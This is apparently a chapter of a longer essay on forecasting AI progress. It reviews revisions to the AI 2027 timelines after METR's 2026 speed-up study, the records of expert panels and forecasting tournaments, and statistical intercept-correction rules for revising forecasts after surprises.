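Halstead's adjustment for the time between an automated coder and AI that matches top experts is harder to classify. He randomly capped each simulated run at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped. In a quarter of runs he also set a six-month minimum. Anyone can rerun these rules, so they amount to a model change in his version of the forecast, even though he presents them as an adjustment.

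Because the group publishes both sets of numbers, people will eventually be able to measure whether its overlays helped. The Bank of England passed up the chance to make a similar comparison in 2013, when it declined to produce a staff forecast separate from the committee's.

### Grading the scenario

The AI Futures Project has also scored *AI 2027* against events. For each quantity in the scenario, it calculates the actual pace of change as a fraction of the predicted pace, then combines the fractions. In February 2026 it put the overall pace at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace.

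| Prediction | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |

In August the group raised its estimate of the pace to 70–90 per cent. Kokotajlo's best guess was 75 per cent, which implies an automated coder in mid-2027. A pace of 60 per cent would imply early 2028.

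The grade depends on how the predictions are averaged and which ones are included. In February, averaging over categories gave 58 to 66 per cent, but averaging over individual predictions gave 75, and their median was 84. The group preferred the categories because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which is less informative about AI's abilities. By August it had dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, so the two grades don't measure the same thing. The list still included public awareness of AI, which was the group's biggest miss but has no bearing on how fast AI improves.

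The grade also leaves out events with no number attached. In the scenario, China pools its AI companies' efforts in mid-2026, and the leading American company secures itself against criminal hackers and insiders. The group judged that neither had happened.

The more serious problem is that averaging the speed-up with revenue and data centres makes overall progress look respectable, even though the scenario depends on AI accelerating AI research. In February, the speed-up was at about 17 per cent of the predicted pace. That was largely because the group had lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start of 2025, so its estimate for the end of the year was close to its original one for the beginning. Assuming a constant pace has the opposite weakness, because it would miss an acceleration that had just begun.

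### The November 2026 update

METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November after 11 weeks of examining internal data and interviewing staff, had found such an acceleration. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the multiple as 1.9, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The multiple ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It concluded that growth in training computation could not explain the acceleration, but the published version omits the evidence.

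Five days later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. This is roughly 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, where 0.8 is AI's share of the acceleration and 0.9 is the total acceleration. The result is sensitive to METR's guess. If AI accounts for half of the acceleration, it falls to 1.45. With the 80 per cent share, the ends of METR's interval give 1.4 and 2.4.

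Under the August model, the probability of a speed-up this large by November was less than 4 per cent, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group. A speed-up of 1.7 would put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, thought there was a 50 per cent chance of this happening before 2029.

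They reached the new date in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| August model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extension of AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extension of the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extension of the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Only the method in the first row uses the full model. The forecasters simulated many futures as before and discarded those without a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026. This is an ordinary update, since the equations and input ranges stayed the same. It is sound if the model was right and an unlikely outcome occurred, but much weaker if the model was wrong, because the few remaining runs come from the edge of the model's range, where nobody had reason to check it. The forecasters discussed what might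 have gone wrong with the model but could not reach a firm conclusion. They used their judgement to weigh all the methods and set their final dates.

The model was wrong about how fast AI speeds up its own development, the part that all three guides shared. This also bears on the August agreement between methods.

### Objections to the new date

Tadepalli (2026) had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier article but changed his mind in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*. He argues that METR did not rule out growth in experimental compute, the computing power researchers use to try out ideas. Companies have good reason to increase it when AI makes researchers more productive. According to a model by Greenblatt, doubling it relative to its trend would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24.

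He also doubts the reported speed-ups. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff put the speed-up in their own work as high as 12 in October. Even a speed-up of 7 would mean the company would rather fire 98 per cent of its researchers than give up frontier AI, and he doubts the staff would agree with that. At OpenAI, the median researcher would give up 40 per cent of headcount or 30 per cent of the team's computing power to keep frontier AI. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3, which would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. The OpenAI question compared frontier AI with GPT-5.2, an older model, so the answers leave out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave.

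His two factors multiply to about 1.4 (1.24 × 1.12), just below METR's interval and well short of 1.9, so they don't fully explain METR's result. Tadepalli accepts that the true effect of AI on researchers was probably larger than the survey implies. But he has shown that AI's share could be well below 80 per cent. That matters for extrapolation because a company can't keep doubling its experimental compute relative to trend.

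He also notes that the forecasters give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, but METR studied only AI research. An AI that is superhuman at research might still lack the data it needs to master other jobs, and METR's report provides no evidence on that question.

Others thought the shift was mostly justified. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the case for a strong move towards shorter timelines is fairly clear, because AI is already speeding up research more than he expected and is improving faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He worries that some people are overreacting, but thinks many are making revisions they should have made months earlier.

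### Learning or over-reaction

| Revision | What changed | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Corrected the misleading graph | Cosmetic |
| December 2025 | Replaced the model and lowered AI's early effect on research | Model change |
| April 2026 | Added new METR data and a faster trend | Ordinary update |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo cut the required time horizon from three years to one | Overlay on an input |
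| August 2026 | Added speed-up and revenue, and the time to retrain AI | Model change |
| August 2026 | Halstead cut 70 per cent to 60, and Lifland moved his date later | Overlay |
| November 2026 | Kept only the runs that match METR's estimate | Ordinary update |
| November 2026 | Weighed several methods to reach 2027 | Overlay |

Kokotajlo moved his dates for AI that matches top experts from 2027 to the end of 2030 in three main steps during the year to January 2026. He then moved his forecasts earlier in April, August and November. A forecaster who makes full use of the evidence shouldn't be able to guess the direction of the next revision, so three moves later followed by three moves earlier suggest that each step was too small. Bernanke found the same incrementalism at the Bank of England. The evidence is weak, though, because six revisions in random directions would change direction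 at most once about one time in five.

The causes of the revisions are more informative than their pattern. Fixing the faults that titotal found was learning, regardless of how the date changed afterwards. Lowering the estimate of AI's early effect on research was a reasonable response to METR's trial, but the trial covered the tools of early 2025, and the new model applied its result to a later period when the tools were much better. The lower estimate was one of the main reasons for the later dates, and the one that METR's November report contradicted most directly.

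Forecasters may also have over-reacted in the other direction. In early 2026, Opus 4.6 prompted Kokotajlo to lower his requirement and Cotra to guess 100 hours, which was probably too high. The November forecast relies on one study of one company, and the group published it within days while warning that the modelling might contain errors.

The return to 2027 doesn't show that the April 2025 model was sound, because the model had acknowledged faults and a faulty model can land near the right date by luck. If no superhuman AI researcher has appeared by the end of 2027, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, the miss will count heavily against the November forecast. It will count much less against Lifland's August forecast, which gave even odds of an automated coder only by January 2030.

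## Expert panels and forecasting tournaments on AI progress

The AI Futures Project publishes its model, so critics could find faults in it, but panels and tournaments mostly have no shared model. Organizers write a question, a date and a rule for settling the answer, and each member replies with a probability or a range, often with written reasons. One member may have fitted a trend line and another may be guessing. Organizers combine the replies, usually by taking the median.

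Some panel members are experts in the subject, and others are superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The idea of superforecasters grew out of a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the tournament showed that tracking people's accuracy can identify forecasters who do much better than simple baselines.

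### What a panel can change

Suppose five panel members give probabilities of 2, 5, 10, 30 and 60 per cent that an AI system will pass some test next year. The median is 10 per cent and the mean is about 21. If the organizers count the last two members twice because they have been more accurate in the past, the median rises to 30 per cent. This is a model change, because the new rule triples the forecast without any member changing their reply.

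| Part of the method | Possible change | Can organizers test it on old replies? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Count accurate members more | Yes |
| Participants | Add AI researchers, or AI systems | Only by leaving people out |
| Questions | Ask about tasks instead of jobs | No |
| Information supplied | Show members how fast scores on older tests rose | No, unless a random half of the members saw it |

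If panel members raise their probabilities after a surprise, the panel has changed its forecast without changing its method. Some members may also have changed how they think, but only their written explanations could show it.

### The MATH forecasts

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems. One was MATH, a set of competition problems that his research group had released. At the time, the best AI system solved 6.9 per cent of it. The forecasting platform Hypermind ran the contest, with a $5,000 prize pool for each question, and paid forecasters by a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities.

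Forecasters predicted that AI would score 12.7 per cent on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, by June 2022. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported an actual score of 50.3 per cent, far out in the tail of the forecasters' distribution. They had expected a little over 50 per cent in 2025, so AI reached that level about three years early. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, predicting 57 per cent when the actual score was about 68. Progress on recognizing images altered to fool the AI was a little slower than they expected.

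The MATH miss depended partly on timing. Google published its score of 50.3 per cent on the day the question closed. Had it published a day later, the best score at closing would have been about 7 per cent, and the forecast would have been too high. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, to predict the 2026 score, and 50.3 per cent was at about the 75th percentile of that forecast. Samotsvety would have been surprised by the score even two or three years later.

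Hypermind's software may have made the forecasts worse by limiting how wide a range people could enter. Eli Lifland, a participant who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, thought a wider range might have fixed his MMLU forecast, but almost certainly not his MATH forecast. A reader of Steinhardt's post suggested the better remedy of looking at how scores on other benchmarks rose after their release. On one language test, the best score had risen from 7.3 to 49 per cent within a year. Organizers could have given forecasters a table of such jumps.

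Some forecasters did better in the next round. Steinhardt added his own forecasts in July 2022, and *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares them with the results a year later. The best MATH score was 69.6 per cent, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters had the MATH result within their range but again missed badly on MMLU. Their median for MMLU was 72.5 per cent, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two published techniques would already give 74.2.

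Much of this improvement came from starting at 50 per cent instead of 7, which is an ordinary update. Steinhardt's forecast offers some evidence of a better method, because he listed the advances he expected and roughly how much each would add, and most of them happened. But he had forgotten that companies train bigger models on more data, and he had expected only some of the listed advances to happen. Two questions are too few to establish that his method was sound, and he assessed the forecast himself.

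### Superforecasters and experts

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half subject experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions with others of their own type, then joined mixed groups and submitted their forecasts again. The organizers rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for giving reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

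By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute analysed them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) and summarized the results in a post on its website, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table shows the average probability each group gave to outcomes that occurred. QuALITY tests how well an AI understands long texts.

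| Result | Superforecasters, % | Experts, % |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| MMLU score | 7.2 | 25 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |

If the four results were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 500 by the experts' forecasts and about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'. The results were not independent, because the same advances in language models raised several scores at once, so these odds exaggerate how wrong each group was. But both groups underestimated how fast the scores would rise, even though members made their final forecasts after the June 2022 jump in MATH scores, which one of them had cited as a warning not to underestimate progress.

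The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, because both also made mistakes in the other direction. Both greatly overestimated how fast green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air would improve.

| | Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of green hydrogen, dollars a kilogram | 7.50 | 4.50 | 3.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from air, million tonnes a year | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

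The superforecasters expected less technological change than the experts in all six cases. This hurt their accuracy when AI advanced rapidly and helped it when green technology stalled. The tournament therefore shows that the superforecasters were more cautious, but makes it hard to say that either group understands technology better.

Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation of individual accuracy, a large gain. The medians still did not beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such algorithms. The Bank of England's inflation forecasts had similar trouble beating a model that used only past inflation.

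Changing the method to weight members by short-run accuracy would do little to change the tournament's estimates of its main subject, long-run risks such as human extinction. Members' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of those risks, and the most accurate quarter disagreed about whether the risks were high or low.

### The forecasts for 2025

A group more optimistic about AI progress forecast benchmark results more accurately. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI for the public, asked 421 people to predict the year's progress. It recruited them mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. Half of the 421 expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared the group's median forecasts with the outcomes.

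| Benchmark | Score when asked | Median forecast | Outcome | Error (+ if forecast too low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 is the human expert standard) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software), % | 55 | 88 | 80.9 | −7.1 |
| Cybench (hacking contests), % | 35 | 62 | 82 | +20 |
| OSWorld (using a computer), % | 24.5 | 60 | 72.6 | +12.6 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics), % | 2 | 40 | 40.7 | +0.7 |

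Some Cybench forecasters had not extended the existing trend. Others thought that AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. The second group was forecasting the companies' behaviour as well as their models' abilities, which a question about published scores requires.

The forecasts for FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified were close partly because of timing. OpenAI announced its o3 model soon after the survey opened. The announcement caused the FrontierMath jump a week after Cotra's answers and raised the best SWE-bench score from 55 to about 72 per cent. AI Digest updated the figures on the survey form only several weeks after its release. Late respondents therefore had a better starting point than early ones, and the median combines both groups' forecasts.

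The revenue forecasts were much worse. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which included an OpenAI number from August 2024. The correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure, and the same growth from the correct figure would have given about $22 billion. The outdated figure therefore accounts for roughly $6 billion of the $14 billion miss, and the rest came from underestimating revenue growth.

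Respondents overestimated public attention, expecting 2 per cent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6 per cent did. An older tournament had a similar mixture of errors. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined 69 settled questions and found no overall bias, because forecasters' underestimates of benchmark scores offset their overestimates of computing power and the number of research papers. The OBR's errors on productivity and employment offset each other in GDP in much the same way. Some of the tournament's questions had little to do with AI progress, since they covered supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

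Epoch AI found that people who expected machines to outdo humans by 2030 forecast 2025 about as accurately as people who expected it later. Giving either group more weight would not have improved the forecast.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest surveys ask thousands of researchers when machines will have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the forecast in a 2016 survey was 45 years away, or about 2061. The forecast had barely changed by the 2022 survey, at 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that a year later, after the release of ChatGPT, it was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

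The same surveys asked when machines could fully automate every occupation. The answer was 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job too, so the dates for tasks and occupations should be close. In 2023 they were 69 years apart. The difference in wording changed the answer about five times as much as the eventful year between the surveys changed the forecast for tasks.

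Forecasts also depend on who answers. Half of AI Digest's respondents expected such machines by 2030, 17 years sooner than the researchers surveyed little more than a year before. The 2023 researcher survey also drew on more conferences and journals than the 2022 one, and most respondents were different people. That could account for some of the 13-year swing, although a shift so large in one year is more likely to be a real change of mind. No change in how the surveys turned answers into a date would explain the swing.

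The 2017 paper gave a good reason to collect such forecasts anyway. Researchers had predicted that AI would reach many smaller milestones within ten years, so it would later be possible to see who had been reliable. That only helps if someone then gives more weight to the reliable researchers' answers.

### Biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute has also asked experts how much AI could help someone cause an epidemic. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3 per cent for 2028, and at 1.5 per cent if an AI could match the best team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

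Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. The institute and the research group SecureBio also found that AI had probably passed a second threshold, on long written questions about biological threats.

A conditional forecast like this resembles a written rule for revising, because the experts said in advance what they would believe if the AI passed the test. It passed, so by their own rule the risk for 2028 rose from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent. But a later survey by the institute, of 77 superforecasters and experts, again gave a median of 0.3 per cent for a similar outbreak in the same year. The participants and the exact definition differed, so this is not a clean test of whether people follow their own rules. It does suggest that people revise their forecasts less after a high test score than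 they expect to beforehand.

They may have been right not to change their forecasts. The later survey accompanied a randomized trial by the non-profit Active Site, which gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. Parry, Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with the results in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*

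| Novices who completed all three core tasks | Internet only, % | Internet and AI, % |
|---|---|---|
| Virology experts' median forecast | 30 | 40 |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8 | 16 |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12 | 27 |
| Outcome | 6.6 | 5.2 |

This time the forecasters overestimated AI, the virologists most of all. The superforecasters' caution helped them again. But the trial is imprecise. With two groups of about equal size, the percentages amount to five successful novices without AI and four with it, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit from AI.

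Three months after the first survey, 65 of the participants answered the same question again, now knowing the results. Their median risk estimate fell modestly, from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Twenty-six people lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it.

The forecasters now expected 7 per cent of novices with AI to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030, both small increases on the latest result. In 2021, the MATH forecasters also predicted a small rise, from 6.9 to 12.7 per cent, and missed a much larger one. Laboratory skill may really improve slowly, because it depends on dexterity as well as advice. But if a better AI model or teaching method gets novices past the hardest step, the new forecasts will be far too low.

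### LEAP

The institute's main project is now the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in 2025 and will run for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy research, along with about 60 superforecasters and more than a thousand members of the public. LEAP reports each group's median separately. Panel members also give written reasons for their answers, which totaled more than 600,000 words in the first three waves. Because the same people answer every time, LEAP's results can show whether a shift comes from people changing their minds or from a change in who was surveyed, which the researcher surveys could not do.

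Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the latest set had only 15 hard problems. The leading models had each solved one before GPT-5.2 solved five, and the experts had expected about two in 2026. The forecast was too low, but on so short a test each additional problem solved adds nearly 7 points.

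In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, LEAP repeated a question for the first time. Members predicted how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who responded both times.

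| Group | Average level, mid-2025 | Average level, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The superforecasters changed their answers most and nearly caught up with the experts. But 74 per cent of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15 per cent raised it by more than a level and 11 per cent lowered it by more than a level. LEAP has not yet shown how members revise after a miss, because this question is about 2040 and no answer has been proved wrong yet. Members might have changed their answers because of the programming test, the news in general, or other people's changes.

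A forecast in the same wave better shows how the experts reason about AI's speed. LEAP asked them to predict the longest 80 per cent time horizon that METR would report by the end of 2026. The longest at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. METR's long-run trend gives 3.5 hours by 31 December, and the faster trend of 2025 gives 5.6. The panel had an up-to-date starting point but seems to have assumed the older, slower rate of growth. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours 6 minutes. Cotra's January forecast also leaned towards the older trend, but the panel had three more months of evidence.

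The panel's dates for artificial general intelligence were also much later than those of the *AI 2027* writers. LEAP defined it as an AI that outperforms strong professionals at almost all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. Asked when most panel members would agree that it exists, if that happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

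In its ninth wave, LEAP made a useful change by asking members for separate forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress. According to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow, and 10 per cent if it is rapid. Readers can now see how much of the disagreement about risk comes from disagreement about speed. But given the biological-risk survey, members may not actually raise their forecasts this much if progress turns out to be rapid.

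Another change affected only the wording of a report. An early question asked members what share of the panel would eventually judge that slow, moderate or rapid progress had come true by 2030, but the first report presented the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios. Readers had been drawing the wrong conclusion from the replies, and comments on *Introducing LEAP* record that the institute corrected the wording after critics objected. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* also criticized the use of only three scenarios, which leaves no option for someone who expects less progress than the slowest one describes.

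The organizers still report medians that count every member of a group equally, though they plan to identify the most accurate members and examine their other beliefs. They may also have to reconsider who belongs on a panel. In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best AI systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters on its test. In February, Good Judgment had complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's summary made superforecasters sound more bullish about such a result than they were. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in whether AI can match them, and it would rather combine superforecasters with AI than replace them. Adding AI systems to a panel would change the method, and organizers could test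 the change by comparing the medians with and without them.

### The Millennium Prize forecast

In November 2026 a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes in 2000. In August and September 2025, LEAP had asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, any of the seven, though it had not asked about the Riemann hypothesis by name. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the median expert's answers.

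| By | LEAP's median expert, % | Chance at the historical rate, % |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10 | 9 |
| 2030 | 20 | 19 |
| 2040 | 60 | 46 |

The last column assumes that mathematicians keep solving these problems at the old rate of one in 25 years, or 4 per cent a year. The median expert's forecast almost exactly matches this baseline up to 2030. A panel that expected AI to make mathematics much faster within five years should have forecast well above it. Few members may have done the calculation, though, and a median can match the baseline by accident.

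Members who gave low probabilities did use that record, and many argued that current AI could apply known techniques but not invent the new concepts such a problem needs. Those who gave high probabilities cited AI's olympiad medals and Google DeepMind's work on another of the seven problems. Some of the low probabilities may have reflected the timing of the prize rather than doubt that AI could find a proof. The rules require at least two years between publication and an award, so many members regarded 2027 and 2030 as nearly impossible whatever AI could do.

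Events with a 10 per cent chance happen one time in ten, so this forecast alone does not show that the panel's judgement was poor. But the 2022 tournament's forecasts for an AI olympiad gold medal were also low, at 2.3 and 8.6 per cent, and *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) notes that several AI systems achieved perfect scores at the 2026 olympiad. The experts also disagreed widely. A quarter of them had given AI at least an even chance of helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2030, and another quarter had given it 10 per cent or less. The median did not show this disagreement, and LEAP can now check whether the more optimistic quarter has also been more accurate on other questions.

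## How AI forecasters should revise after a capability surprise

After a capability surprise, a forecaster has to decide how much of the latest error to carry into the next forecast, which depends on the type of error. An outlier affects only one measurement. A level shift lasts, but the series then grows as before. After a trend break, the old forecast falls further behind with each measurement.

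Economists have a simple repair called an intercept correction, which adds the old forecast's latest error to the next forecast. The table shows the errors over four periods when forecasters make no correction and when they make one each time.

| What happened | Errors without correction | Errors with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier of 3 | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 3, −3, 0, 0 |
| Level shift of 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 0, 0, 0 |
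| Trend break of 1 per period | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

The correction removes the whole bias after a level shift. After an outlier, it creates a second error as large as the first. After a trend break, it leaves the forecast permanently one step behind.

Real errors also contain noise, and the correction copies the last period's noise into the next forecast. Suppose the level has shifted by d, and each period's noise has a standard deviation of s. Without the correction, the average squared error is d² + s². The correction removes d, but the error becomes the new noise minus the old noise, so the average squared error is 2s². Correcting helps only if the shift is larger than s.

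Forecasters can also add half of the error, which gives d²/4 + 1.25s². The table shows the typical error (RMSE) when s is 1.

| Size of the shift | No correction | Half the error | The whole error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

Correcting by half is never the worst choice, so it is a sensible default after a single miss, when nobody yet knows how large the shift is.

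### Using the correction as a test

Forecasters made these adjustments for decades without knowing why they worked. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026) recall in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors* that people used to call them "con adjustments". Hendry once asked at a Federal Reserve meeting why an economist would adjust his forecasts if his model was good. He changed his mind after advising a parliamentary committee on economic forecasting in 1991.

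Their rule uses the correction to find out what kind of miss has occurred.

1. Compare each month's figure with the forecast made a month earlier. If the error is too large to be chance, enter it in the model as a one-off, so that the old trend stays exactly as it was.
2. If the next error is also large, has the same sign and is bigger, the first was probably not an outlier. Add a new trend that starts at the break.
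3. Keep the new trend if the model no longer needs the one-off corrections, and if the new trend fits better than a step or a trend of another shape.
4. Forecast with it until the next large error.

The new trend can be a straight line, which adds 1, 2, 3 and 4 times the first error in successive months, or a damped curve, which adds 1, 1.6, 2 and 2.3 times. Step 1 matters because a forecaster who re-estimates the old trend every month bends it slightly toward the new figures, which hides the break.

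Castle and colleagues tried the rule on 10,000 simulated series, each with 80 observations before the break. When the break was at least four times as large as the noise, one observation was enough to detect it more than 90 per cent of the time. Detecting a break twice as large as the noise took two observations, and four or five were enough for almost any break. When there was no break, the test raised a false alarm about 1 per cent of the time, as designed. Adding a new trend when there was no break made the forecasts slightly worse, mostly when the forecaster had only one observation to go on.

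### The test on British inflation

They then applied the rule to monthly consumer prices in Britain, using an index that includes homeowners' housing costs. At the start, in March 2021, their model had prices rising by 0.85 per cent a year. The rule found four breaks in three years.

| First large error | Large errors before the new trend | New trend forecasts prices until | Typical error in the price level |
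|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 2 | September 2021 | 0.15% |
| October 2021 | 2 | March 2022 | 0.40% |
| April 2022 | 2 | September 2023 | 0.47% |
| October 2023 | 1 | March 2024 | about 0.2% |

The third forecast is the impressive one. It followed prices for 16 months, through the peak of inflation and most of the way down, and the rule would have produced it before the Bank of England made most of its interest rate rises. Part of this success is arithmetic, because annual inflation compares prices with a year earlier and so falls once a steep rise is more than a year old. The damped curve is also designed to slow down.

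In their companion article on the Bank's errors, Castle and colleagues report "substantial gains" in accuracy over the Bank's projections. The rule had some advantages in that comparison. It can start a new forecast every month, while the Bank publishes one every quarter. It also only has to follow a price index, while the Bank has to explain why prices are rising and what a change in interest rates would do. Castle and colleagues accept that their method doesn't show why a break happened or when the next one will come.

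A more serious objection is that Castle, Doornik and Hendry devised the rule after the event. An earlier version of their paper, *Forecasting UK Inflation over 2021–2024* (2025), argued that anyone who had the method in April 2022 would have made the same forecasts. That is true only if the person had also made the same choices. The second trend is a straight line, while the other three are damped. They started it in August 2021, two months before the first large error, because a chart suggested that date. For the fourth break they relied on one error instead of two, because the method had worked so well until then. Each choice is reasonable, but a forecaster in 2022 would have faced many reasonable choices without knowing how they would turn out.

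The last trend is the best evidence that the rule is more than hindsight. The 2025 version predicted that it would fail once inflation stabilized. A later extension of the forecast to August 2024 was generally too low, but the typical error was only 0.43 per cent.

### A time-horizon forecast that misses

AI forecasters can apply the same reasoning to time horizons if they measure errors in doublings. For example, a forecaster might expect the horizon to double every six months.

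| Half-year | Old trend, hours | Measured, hours | Error, doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.8 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | +1 |
| 3 | 8 | 22.6 | +1.5 |
| 4 | 16 | ? | ? |

If the trend has broken, the next error will be 2 doublings, and the forecast for the fourth half-year should be 16 × 2² = 64 hours. If the level has shifted, the intercept correction adds the latest error, giving 16 × 2^1.5, or about 45 hours.

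Forecasters often make the second forecast without realizing that they are correcting anything. They apply the old growth rate to the latest measurement, which gives the same answer, 22.6 × 2 = 45. The median expert on the LEAP panel seems to have done this in spring 2026. If the trend really has broken, the next measurement will exceed this forecast by half a doubling, and the one after that will exceed its own updated forecast by the same amount. The errors never grow, so nothing signals a break. A forecaster who updates this way should also keep scoring the old trend line. Castle and colleagues similarly suggest that an agency could publish the corrected forecast and record the uncorrected one.

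How sure the forecaster can be of a trend break depends on the noise. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the 95 per cent interval around a METR estimate often runs from half to twice the estimate. That is a standard deviation of about half a doubling. With that much noise, the three errors are about 2.7 times as likely under a trend break as under a level shift, and more than a thousand times as likely as under no change. Something has clearly changed, but the forecaster can't yet be sure whether it was the trend or only the level. If the two explanations seemed equally likely beforehand, a forecast weighted by their updated probabilities would be between 50 and 60 hours.

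This assumes that the three measurements have independent noise. But METR thinks its biggest source of uncertainty is which tasks happen to be in its suite, and every AI attempts mostly the same tasks. Some of the noise is therefore shared and cancels when forecasters compare one AI with the next, which strengthens the case for a trend break.

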